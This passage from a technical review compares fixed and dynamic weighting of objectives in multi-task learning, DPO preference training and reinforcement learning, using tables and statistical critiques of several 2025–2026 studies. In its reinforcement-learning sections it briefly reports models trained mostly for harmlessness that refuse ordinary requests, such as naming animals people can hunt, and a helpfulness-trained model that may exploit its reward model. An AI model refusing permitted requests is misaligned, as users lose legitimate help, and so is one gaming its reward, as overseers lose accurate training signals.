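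For QM9, Gama and Grassi used weights from a run with a lower learning rate, because weights from the run with the best learning rate gave unstable results, with shortfalls between about 50% and 95%. Weights that work at the end of a dynamic run may be hard to train with from the start.

Gama and Grassi also explain why the weights hardly moved in the translation experiments. Translation into French and translation into Chinese use the same loss and the same kind of output, so their gradients tend to have similar lengths, and most dynamic methods then assign nearly equal weights. Gama and Grassi tested this by training a network to classify both digits or reconstruct both, and most methods' weights stayed near 0.5. DPO for helpfulness and harmlessness is similar at first, since both losses have the same form and start at $\log 2$. The resemblance may fade if one objective is much easier than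 the other.

*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) makes a wider comparison that includes a search over fixed weights. The table covers driving scenes (NuScenes), street scenes (CityScapes) and indoor scenes (NYUv2). Lower scores are better, and a negative score means the shared model beat the single-task models on average. FAMO adjusts weights so that all losses fall at similar rates, and FairGrad chooses them by a fairness criterion.

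| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| MGDA | 5.57 | 22.88 | 0.11 |
| PCGrad | 4.41 | 10.07 | −1.04 |
| GradNorm | 1.07 | 12.11 | 0.96 |
| IMTL (gradient version) | 0.63 | 0.71 | −3.32 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 1.35 | 4.92 | −0.29 |
| FAMO | 2.87 | −0.92 | −1.73 |
| FairGrad | 0.67 | 0.65 | −6.35 |
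| AutoScale (condition number) | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.67 |

The searched fixed weights have the best average on every dataset, and equal weights are always well behind. However, the comparison favours the search, because taking the best of 20 runs partly selects for luck. The search is also slow. One NuScenes run takes 156 hours, so 20 would take more than 3,000.

AutoScale combines dynamic and fixed weighting. It adjusts the weights during the first fifth of training, then averages the last few sets and uses that average for the remaining steps. The version in the table chooses weights that keep the matrix of task gradients well conditioned, roughly meaning that no task's gradient is much longer than the others or nearly a copy of them. With a single training run, its results are close to those of the searched weights on NuScenes, but less close on the other two datasets.

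The ranking of dynamic methods is much less stable than the result for searched weights. MGDA outperformed equal weights on NYUv2 in this comparison, but it did worse than fixed weights on the same dataset in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar inconsistency across image datasets. In its experiments, a compute-heavy grid search over fixed weights reduced the imbalance between tasks. Starting from a large pretrained vision model didn't remove the imbalance.

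Hu and colleagues raise a theoretical objection to treating these results as final. They proved that fixed weights can miss balanced solutions in small linear networks. They don't dispute Xin and colleagues' measurements, but they argue that a theorem about convex losses can't explain why fixed weights work so well in neural networks, and they call for a theory that does.

### Conflict or gradient length

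If dynamic methods help by resolving gradient conflict, their advantage should be largest where the conflict is worst. Gama and Grassi's results seem to fit this. They averaged the cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient, and found values of about 0.7 where equal weights did well, 0.45 on the harder CityScapes problems and 0.3 on QM9.

But this measure falls as the number of tasks grows, even without conflict. If $k$ gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with their mean. That is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven, the number in QM9. Unequal gradient lengths lower the average further. The pattern may therefore reflect the number of tasks and the differences in gradient length more than opposing directions.

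In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the imbalance between tasks correlated strongly with the lengths of the gradients and not with the angles between them. Scaling each loss according to its gradient length did about as well as an exhaustive search over fixed weights. Yang and colleagues likewise found that the better fixed weightings gave the tasks gradients of similar length.

In September 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues isolated gradient conflict in a model closer to a language model. For *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026), they trained small transformers to generate a coloured grid from a description and to answer questions about such grids, sharing every parameter between the two tasks. Across 63 configurations, the amount of conflict early in training had a rank correlation of only −0.20 with the final held-out score, and the confidence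 interval included zero. As they removed more of the conflicting part of the generation gradient, the conflict fell but the score stayed flat.

In the same experiments, plain summing averaged 0.814 across the two held-out accuracies, PCGrad 0.820, CAGrad 0.818 and MGDA 0.694. MGDA generated grids perfectly but answered only 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% for plain summing. By the end of MGDA's runs, the length of the generation gradient was 0.4% of that of the question-answering gradient, so MGDA's rule would have put almost all the weight on generation, which the model had already mastered.

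## Held-out results with DPO losses

In preference data, the same pair of answers often has opposite labels under two objectives. Supervised benchmarks can't show what happens in these cases. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 compare fixed and dynamic weights in this setting, training with one DPO-type loss per objective and testing on unseen data.

### MGDA-Decoupled on UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for one epoch on 49,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with one DPO loss for each of the dataset's four qualities. GPT-4o compared the models' answers to the 15,000 test prompts with the best-rated answers in the dataset, once overall and once for each quality. The table shows the overall net win rates (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses).

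| Training method | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| One DPO loss on the summed scores | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Uniform fixed weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| Group DRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA with unit-length gradients | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

Before rounding, MGDA-Decoupled improved on the starting model by 2.3 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen, more than any other method. But uniform weights alone achieved nearly half of the Gemma gain and most of the Qwen gain, leaving MGDA-Decoupled ahead of them by 1.2 points for Gemma and 0.7 for Qwen. The next table shows that this lead is mostly even smaller on single objectives.

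| Lead over uniform weights | Instruction-following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled, Gemma | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, Qwen | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Unit-length MGDA, Gemma | −1.2 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Unit-length MGDA, Qwen | +0.7 | +1.9 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Group DRO, Gemma | −0.6 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Group DRO, Qwen | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

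MGDA-Decoupled beats uniform weights in all eight comparisons, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues take this as a sign that it gets closer to the Pareto front. But these comparisons provide much less evidence than eight independent ones would. GPT-4o judged the same answers on four overlapping criteria, so a training run that happens to turn out well will tend to score well on all of them. For example, the unit-length version of MGDA is worse than uniform weights on every objective for Gemma and better on every objective for Qwen.

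The significance tests compare the trained models only with the starting model. For Gemma, Group DRO's overall gain of 1.5 points over that model was not significant, so MGDA-Decoupled's lead of 1.2 points over uniform weights would probably not be significant either. With 15,000 prompts, each overall net win rate has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8 points from the choice of prompts alone.

Uniform weights were also the only fixed weights on the losses that they tried. They call this a neutral baseline because all four datasets come from the same source and no objective has priority. Equal weights are a sensible default, but the multi-task experiments showed that the best fixed weights are often far from equal. It can also matter whether a developer applies fixed weights to the losses or to the scores. For Qwen, summing the four losses did 2.2 points better than summing the four scores and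 training on a single preference. That difference is three times as large as MGDA-Decoupled's lead over the summed losses.

### AMoPO's sampled weights

In *AMoPO*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes for helpfulness, correctness and instruction-following on HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. Their loss has the same logistic form as DPO's but uses the average log-probability per token instead of the implicit reward, so training needs no reference model. The prompt also includes the objective the response should serve and the response's score.

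The algorithm bases each objective's weight on the model's confidence, measured by the mean and variance of the probabilities it gives to the response tokens. For each objective, it draws a random number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, then turns the draws into weights with a softmax. Since the objectives share the same responses and differ only in the prompt, their means are probably close, and the weights will mostly scatter around equal values. With three objectives, equal means and a standard deviation of 0.3, an objective whose draw is one standard deviation above the other two gets a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.33. This looks more like random loss weighting than a response to conflict between objectives.

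The next table compares sampled weights with equal fixed weights on three public benchmarks. The first two give win rates against GPT-4 answers, and MT-Bench gives a rating out of 10.

| Model size | Weights | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Fixed | 57.6 | 65.2 | 8.44 |
| 7B | Sampled | 58.5 | 64.4 | 8.63 |
| 14B | Fixed | 63.6 | 72.8 | 8.97 |
| 14B | Sampled | 63.9 | 73.4 | 9.0 |
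| 32B | Fixed | 65.3 | 88.4 | 9.1 |
| 32B | Sampled | 69.3 | 92.0 | 9.3 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so the win rates have standard errors of roughly 1.3 to 2.1 points. The differences for the two smaller models are well within those standard errors. For the largest model they are 4.0 and 3.6 points, a little under two standard errors of the difference if the two models' results are independent. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding which objective to prioritise. That may be true, but a result at one model size is weak evidence for it.

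Most of AMoPO's advantage over competing methods doesn't depend on the sampled weights. With the 14-billion-parameter model, AMoPO scored 63.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 63.6% for a version with the same loss and prompts but fixed weights, and 59.0% for the best competing method.

These benchmarks use prompts from different sources than the training data, so they test transfer as well as performance on new prompts. However, they measure overall quality and can't show whether one objective improved while another got worse. The judge was the same version of GPT-4o that had produced the instruction-following scores for training.

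### RACO on conflicting objectives

The RACO experiments are the most relevant here because their objectives conflict more and their fixed-weight baseline covers several weightings. Chen and colleagues compared RACO with a fixed weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, training every method with weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 on the first objective.

One task was summarising Reddit posts with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first version of this task, the objectives were quality, judged by human annotators, and conciseness, where the shorter summary was always preferred. The two labels differed on 60% of the 92,858 pairs. On 2,000 held-out pairs, RACO had the outermost Pareto front for both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama's quality score, but only RACO also improved its conciseness score.

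The scoring rule reveals where this joint improvement comes from. For each pair, the score is $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))$, which is close to 1 if the policy gives the winner a much higher probability than the loser. If the labels disagree, the winner on quality is the loser on conciseness. The two scores are then $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$, which add up to 1 for any policy. If 60% of the held-out pairs also have opposite labels, the average scores satisfy

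$$m_{\text{quality}}+m_{\text{concise}}=0.6+0.8\,a,$$

where $a$ is the average score on the pairs whose labels agree. Both averages can rise together only if $a$ rises. RACO's outer front therefore means that it ranked the uncontroversial pairs better at a given trade-off, since no method can improve both scores on a pair with opposite labels.

Fixed weights might have matched RACO with more steps or a different learning rate, because both methods move toward stationary points of the same weighted loss. Chen and colleagues tuned RACO's correction radius $c$ for each model family, but they report no similar search for the fixed-weight baseline, which used a library's default settings. For the summaries, they also compared values of $c$ using the same kind of validation scores that they report as results. Tuning probably gave RACO a modest advantage, since results changed little between $c=0.35$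 and $c=0.45$.

A second version of the task replaced conciseness with faithfulness to the original post. The policies summarised 2,000 test posts, and two separate models scored the summaries for quality and faithfulness. RACO again had the better Pareto front, most clearly at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. These results are stronger evidence than the ranking scores because they are based on text the policies wrote.

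The safety experiments used instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, trained on helpfulness and harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward and cost models released with that family of datasets scored the answers, and RACO had a better trade-off for all four trained models. GPT-5.1, instructed to prioritise harmlessness, then compared RACO's answers with those of each baseline.

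Results were more mixed with GPT-5.1 as the judge, with RACO's win rates ranging from 43% to 79%. RACO generally won with instruction-tuned Qwen and base Gemma, but with the other two models it lost to at least one baseline when the weight on helpfulness was 0.2 or 0.5. Chen and colleagues explain that RACO's answers in those cases were much more helpful but slightly less harmless, so they lost under a judge that prioritises harmlessness.

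There were probably few test prompts as well. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/166, which would fit 166 prompts, or 83 with ties counted as half a win. With 166 prompts, the 95% margin of error around a rate of 50% is about 8 points. At least ten of RACO's wins exceed that margin, but none of its losses do. GPT-5.1's judgements therefore favour RACO overall, but there are too few prompts to settle the close comparisons.

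Removing the clipping worsened the results at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 but made little difference at 0.5. Clipping turns the correction back towards the fixed-weight gradient, so this ablation shows that a large departure from the user's weights was harmful. The evidence that a small departure is better than none comes from the comparison with the fixed-weight baseline, not from this ablation.

### Why the gaps are small

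Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute the small differences between their methods to correlated objectives, responses shared between the datasets, the KL penalty and little room for improvement. Other studies allow a rough check of each explanation.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often UltraFeedback's helpfulness label disagrees with each of the others when both express a preference. The rate was 16% for instruction-following, 18% for honesty and 19% for truthfulness. When two labels agree, their DPO losses are identical, so any weights that sum to one give the same update. Weights can therefore affect training only through pairs with opposite labels and pairs on which one objective has a tie. In the Reddit data, where RACO's advantage appeared, the share of opposite labels was more than three times as high.

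Shared responses limit the differences further. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, write the expected DPO gradient of objective $k$ on one pair as

$$(q-p_k)\,h,$$

where $q$ is the policy's implicit probability of preferring the first response, $p_k$ is the probability that objective $k$ prefers it, and $h$ is a vector that all objectives share. On any one pair, then, the gradients all lie along the same line and differ only in a single number. Helpfulness and harmlessness pairs from different conversations, as in HH-RLHF, have no such link.

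Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that the KL penalty makes the gradients more alike by pulling every objective towards the reference model. By the formula, two gradients on a single pair point the same way only if $q$ is above both values of $p_k$ or below both. At the reference policy, where $q$ is 0.5, opposite preferences therefore conflict however large $\beta$ is.

A large $\beta$ does limit how much the final policies can differ. Suppose one weighting leads to an implicit preference of 60% for one response over another, and a second weighting leads to 80%. With $\beta=0.1$, a common choice, the two policies' log-odds between the responses differ by 9.8. With the value of 0.5 that Vári-Kakas and colleagues used to keep training stable, they differ by only 2.0. Their learning rate was also low, though the text gives $5\times10^{-7}$ and the appendix $10^{-7}$. At either rate, even a large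 change in the objective weights might barely change the answers after one epoch.

Limited room for improvement is a less convincing explanation. Before training, Gemma already beat the best answers in the dataset while Qwen lost to them by 64 points, yet the gap between MGDA-Decoupled and uniform weights was no larger for Qwen. However, Qwen has only half a billion parameters and may lack the capacity to use that room.

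The active-learning study by Vu and colleagues also shows how much the dataset matters. It trained every policy with RACO's clipped update at equal weights, with no fixed-weight arm, and varied only how pairs were chosen for labelling. Each method could request 1,800 labels over six rounds. For Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, choosing pairs by their expected gradients instead of at random raised the average reward from 9.37 to 10.72, many times the variation between evaluation seeds. On UltraFeedback, where rewards are on a different scale, the same change raised the average from 79.69 to 80.01, about as much as the scores varied between seeds. If changing the training pairs barely affects the scores on UltraFeedback, changing the weights can't be expected to affect them much either.

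Vu and colleagues also tried excluding the pairs on which objectives disagree, which lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, most strongly for two models on PKU-SafeRLHF. These conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the pairs their method selected from PKU-SafeRLHF and 29–44% of those from UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback share is higher than Tsoi and Dönmez's rates partly because a pair counts as conflicting if any two of the four objectives disagree, and because the method preferentially selects such pairs.

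Some conflicts contain useful information, and others are close to noise. In one example, a bare refusal to help with a phishing website scored higher on harmlessness, while a refusal that offered legitimate alternatives scored much higher on helpfulness. In another, both responses refused in nearly the same words to give a senator's home address, and the labels disagreed only because of small differences in phrasing. If a method reacts to every conflict, part of its training will go to pairs like the second. The study has no fixed-weight arm, so it can't show whether a plain weighted sum would have learned as much from the useful conflicts.

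### What a fair comparison needs

The most important requirement is a sweep of fixed weights. With two objectives, five to nine weightings are enough to draw a front, and the dynamic method must be swept too if it takes weights as an input. RACO's experiments meet this requirement, but those on MGDA-Decoupled and AMoPO don't. With four objectives, a full sweep takes too much compute. A less demanding test, used with GradNorm, is to retrain with the weights fixed at their averages from a dynamic run. None of the three studies reports this test.

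Both families also need equal tuning of the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of steps, on prompts excluded from the final test. In the translation experiments, a coarse grid of learning rates was enough to produce an apparent gain. For DPO, reporting the KL divergence from the reference model would help, since a method may score better only because it moved the policy further.

Several training runs with different random seeds are necessary when the differences are about one point. The error estimates in these studies mostly don't measure variation between training runs. Vári-Kakas and colleagues resampled the test prompts, and Vu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three seeds. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once and acknowledge that they can't say how much the results vary between runs. Training five weightings with two methods and three seeds would take 30 runs.

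The judge should be independent of the training signal. GPT-4 generated UltraFeedback's labels, and the closely related GPT-4o judged MGDA-Decoupled. In the active-learning study, the reward models that labelled the training pairs also scored the test answers. The proposed method was best in all nine settings by those models' average reward, but in only six by GPT-4o's win rates. RACO's results also looked clearer under reward models from the same family as the training data than under GPT-5.1.

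Even an independent judge's scores can reflect repetition in the answers rather than a conflict between objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez trained fixed-weight MODPO models on UltraFeedback, and at every weight the models scored below the starting model on the second objective. They were writing answers of up to about 970 words, almost all of them with repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with controls on repetition, scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Training on HelpSteer, a similar dataset with human labels, had raised correctness by 0.07 at one of the weights. Because decoding settings can affect scores more than training does, a comparison of weighting methods should report the length and repetitiveness of the answers and check whether the ranking holds under a second decoding setting.

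## Held-out results in reinforcement learning

DPO uses the same training pairs whatever weights the developer chooses, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates the responses it learns from. The weights therefore affect both what it learns from its current responses and which responses it samples next, so a poor weighting early in training can do damage that better weights later can't easily repair.

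### How weights shape later samples

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) describes an idealised training step that multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is its weighted reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If only two responses to a prompt are likely, each step changes the log-odds between them by $\eta$ times the difference in their weighted rewards.

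Suppose one response is a long, correct solution and the other is a short, wrong answer. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on conciseness, the long solution scores 0.4 and the short answer scores 0.6. If both start with a probability of 50% and $\eta=1$, the short answer's probability rises to 88% after 10 steps and 98% after 20.

In this example, all eight answers in a GRPO group are short 36% of the time after 10 steps and 86% of the time after 20. Such a group gives no training signal because all its rewards are equal. If a dynamic method raises the weight on accuracy to 0.6 at step 20, the model is by then producing few long solutions to reward. Under DPO, the long solution would still be in the dataset, so the new weights would take effect at once.

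The timing of a weight change matters more in reinforcement learning, which could favour dynamic weights if they react early enough. Some experiments that test this use reward models trained on preference labels, and others use tasks where a program can check the answer.

### Learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness

Li and colleagues tested GAPO, the version of MGDA that rescales each gradient, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness learned from PKU-SafeRLHF preferences. They trained Mistral-7B with PPO on prompts from that dataset, then evaluated it on about 8,200 held-out prompts from the same dataset and 8,552 from HH-RLHF. The table shows the average scores and the share of PKU-SafeRLHF answers that the cost model rated harmless.

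| Training | PKU helpful | PKU harmless | PKU share harmless | HH helpful | HH harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL (adaptive reward weights) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 80% | 12.37 | 8.54 |
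| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% | 12.87 | 9.58 |

The harmlessness-only model gets its near-perfect score by refusing to answer most prompts. Averaging the two objectives would hide this, because the model's average on PKU-SafeRLHF is 2.92, higher than the starting model's 2.06.

Safe RLHF hardly changed harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting the safety constraint, so the weight on harmlessness fell quickly. The scores support this, since the starting model's average cost was −1.78, already below the threshold of zero. The weak result is therefore due more to the threshold than to constrained training, and a stricter threshold would have kept more weight on harmlessness.

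GAPO has the best balance in the table, but every other method there that trains on both objectives also changes its weights during training, so the table can't show whether dynamic weights beat fixed ones. Li and colleagues tested this separately by comparing P-GAPO, which applies the user's weights to unit-length gradients, with PPO on a fixed weighted sum of rewards. P-GAPO was mostly better when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and the fixed sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. They attribute the fixed sum's advantage to its more direct pursuit of the user's main objective. Both methods beat averaging the parameters of the two single-objective models.

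The HH-RLHF results also test transfer, because none of the policies were trained on those prompts. The helpfulness-only model was the most helpful on PKU-SafeRLHF but scored about 3 points below GAPO in helpfulness on HH-RLHF. It may have learned to exploit the reward model in ways that worked mainly on the training prompts. Fast RL and MGDA also beat it on HH-RLHF, so the benefit may come from training on both objectives, whatever the weighting method. Scoring a fixed-weight model on the same prompts would have settled this.

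The models that provided the training rewards also graded the test answers. As a check, GPT-4o compared the answers with the starting model's on 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. GAPO with $p=1$ did clearly better than with $p=2$ in this comparison, although the reward models had rated them almost equally. In one published example, a user asks for the surface area of a 20-sided die. GAPO with $p=1$ is the only model to use the right formula throughout, but for a side of one inch it gives 43.3 square inches instead of 8.7, the kind of error a learned reward can miss.

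### Choosing which weights to practise

In a more recent experiment on learned preferences, *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B to follow weights written in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The reward for each prompt is an ordinary weighted sum. Their method, MAESTRO, adapts how often training draws each set of weights, shifting towards those on which the current policy performs worst.

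The MAESTRO paper compares its method with three fixed ways of drawing the weights: mostly near the extremes, evenly, and mostly near equal weights. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO had a modestly better Pareto front than all three for harmlessness and helpfulness, and a much better one for humour and helpfulness. Drawing mostly near equal weights was the best fixed choice for the first pair and the worst for the second. A developer could tune this choice for each pair, but would need extra training runs.

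Lee and colleagues then scored the existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had used in training, and MAESTRO stayed ahead. Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a model to hit target reward values, did well under the original reward models but very poorly under the new ones. MAESTRO's lead is more convincing than GAPO's because it doesn't depend on one pair of reward models.

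MAESTRO also matched or beat policies trained separately for each fixed weighting, using 8.95 GPU hours compared with 101.94 for eleven separate policies. Each separate policy took about 9.3 hours, so a developer who already knows the right weights would save almost no GPU time. The extreme settings still produce needless refusals. With all the weight on harmlessness, MAESTRO's model refused to name animals that a person can hunt for fun. With equal weights, it listed several and recommended checking local laws.

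### Accuracy, conciseness and clarity in mathematics

Lu and colleagues make the strongest claim for dynamic weights, reporting that their two algorithms consistently dominate fixed weights. Their evidence comes from checkable tasks. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems and received a reward of 0 or 1 for each of three objectives. Accuracy required the correct final answer, conciseness required a response shorter than the average so far, and clarity required explicit steps, which a program detected from words such as "first" and "second".

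The next table shows accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity on the test set, averaged over the checkpoints on each run's Pareto front. The numbers in brackets are the weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The last row comes from the experiments on the hypervolume-guided algorithm, which used a constant learning rate.

| Weights | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 83.6% / 831 / 0.948 | 76.4% / 1,375 / 0.830 | 81.5% / 1,100 / 0.905 |
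| Fixed, equal | 83.0% / 861 / 0.960 | 76.0% / 1,336 / 0.850 | 82.0% / 847 / 0.937 |
| Fixed (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) | 83.5% / 842 / 0.950 | 75.5% / 1,361 / 0.825 | 83.0% / 824 / 0.940 |
| Gradient-based | 83.6% / 650 / 0.980 | 80.2% / 1,202 / 0.868 | 82.0% / 701 / 0.980 |
| Fixed (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), constant learning rate | 83.7% / 650 / 0.970 | 77.8% / 676 / 0.985 | 83.0% / 565 / 0.967 |

The gradient-based weights clearly do better than the first three rows. Under GRPO and RLOO the gain is mostly shorter, clearer answers, and under REINFORCE accuracy rises as well. But in the last row, fixed weights can do about as well under GRPO, and better on some measures under the other two algorithms. The gradient-based experiments used a decaying learning rate and effectively disabled clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. These training settings seem to matter at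 least as much as the weights. In a later comparison on more datasets and models, Lu and colleagues used the same constant learning rate for every method, and the gradient-based weights still had the best Pareto fronts overall.

The hypervolume-guided algorithm beat fixed weights on all three measures in four of nine comparisons, one or two for each reinforcement learning algorithm. Under GRPO, its extra factor should cancel out, so the GRPO results give a rough idea of how much runs vary by chance. In those results, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.8 points, and length by up to 82 tokens. The gradient-based method used about 180 fewer tokens than the shortest fixed-weight run, which is well outside that range, but many of the smaller differences are not.

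Speed is the other claimed advantage. This table shows the average number of training steps needed to reach the checkpoints on the front.

| Algorithm | Fixed | Gradient-based | Fixed | Hypervolume-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.5 | 62.6 | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| REINFORCE | 68.5 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| RLOO | 68.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 | 62.5 |

Gradient-based weights saved about 6 steps on average, and hypervolume-guided weights saved none. But a gradient-based run took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 14 for a hypervolume-guided run of the same number of epochs. If fixed weights take about as long per step as the hypervolume-guided algorithm, the gradient-based method under GRPO needs 12% fewer steps than fixed weights but about 50% more time. The REINFORCE results with a constant learning rate come from the fastest-converging of three runs, for both fixed and hypervolume-guided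 weights, because runs with identical settings converged at very different speeds.

Gains were smaller and less consistent in an independent test. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. They compared equal weights with the gradient-based rule and with their own method, which weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean. The table shows accuracy on a separate benchmark.

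| Weights | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, GDPO | 3B, GRPO | 3B, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | 32.55% | 33.82% | 36.27% | 35.58% |
| Gradient-based | 33.41% | 33.93% | 35.60% | 36.43% |
| SAW | 33.53% | 34.02% | 36.35% | 36.62% |

Gradient-based weights helped in three cases and hurt in one. SAW was best in all four, but two of its leads over equal weights were only 0.08 and 0.20 points. With equal weights, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy by 1.27 points for the smaller model and lowered it by 0.69 for the larger, so the way rewards are normalised can matter as much as the weights. One risk of SAW is that, among pass-or-fail rewards, it puts the most weight on the one the model fails most often, even if the model can't learn it. Its ratio is 3 when 10% of answers pass and 0.33 when 90% do.

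The outcome of such comparisons also depends on which fixed weights are the baseline. For video reasoning, *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) reports that accuracy ranged from 37.8 to 42.9 and average length from 468 to 1,180 tokens across four settings of a single weight ratio.

### Nine algorithms and a control

Lu and Jiang made the broadest comparison, covering nine algorithms and their own controller, COVER. Five of the nine set weights on the rewards: equal fixed weights, the gradient-based rule from the 2025 paper, a Lagrangian method, smooth Tchebycheff and PAMA, which applies MGDA's minimum-norm idea to rewards. The other four combine gradients: MGDA, GradNorm, FAMO and Nash-MTL, which treats the update as a bargain between objectives.

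They wanted to know how often training improves some objectives while another declines. By their definition, an objective suffers cross-objective interference if it meets both of these conditions:

- It falls from its peak by more than 15% of the range it covered during training, and by more than the typical noise between evaluations.
- At least one other objective improves after that peak.

For example, if accuracy rises from 0.02 to 0.50 and then falls to 0.36 while clarity keeps improving, the fall is 29% of the range and counts as interference, even though the model is still far more accurate than when it started.

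Three small models were trained on MATH-500 with each of the ten methods under REINFORCE and evaluated on a separate test split. Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, always in accuracy. Eighteen of these were on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, PAMA failed to learn, and only equal fixed weights showed interference. Under GRPO, about 20 of the 30 runs showed interference, again almost all on Qwen2.5.

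Unstable training alone could cause a fall in accuracy, so Lu and Jiang also trained the Qwen2.5 base model on one objective at a time. They averaged the results over three seeds.

| Trained for | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Clarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
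| All three, equal fixed weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |
| All three, gradient-based weights | 0.361 | 0.135 | 0.994 | 112 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from joint training. The accuracy-only model reached a clarity of 0.893 without any reward for clarity, so accuracy conflicts mainly with conciseness. The conciseness reward probably makes this conflict worse because it compares each response with the average length of all earlier ones, so the standard keeps getting stricter as responses shrink.

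The last two rows also directly compare the 2025 algorithm with fixed weights over repeated runs, and the results are almost identical.

The algorithms differ more on instruction-following. Lu and Jiang trained on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and defined helpfulness as word count, up to 150 words.

| Weights | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
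| Fixed, equal | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Fixed (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| Gradient-based | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |

The gradient-based rule again ends close to equal weights. Models trained with MGDA and FAMO reach almost perfect helpfulness, but a model trained with fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 is nearly as helpful and follows more instructions. The model trained with the Lagrangian method follows the most instructions but does not meet the method's conciseness threshold of 0.85. Training with Smooth Tchebycheff collapses to one-token responses, and training with PAMA collapses to responses of the maximum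 length.

With equal fixed weights, interference also appeared in programming and summarisation. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. On the easier mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.85.

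### PKU-SafeRLHF without preference labels

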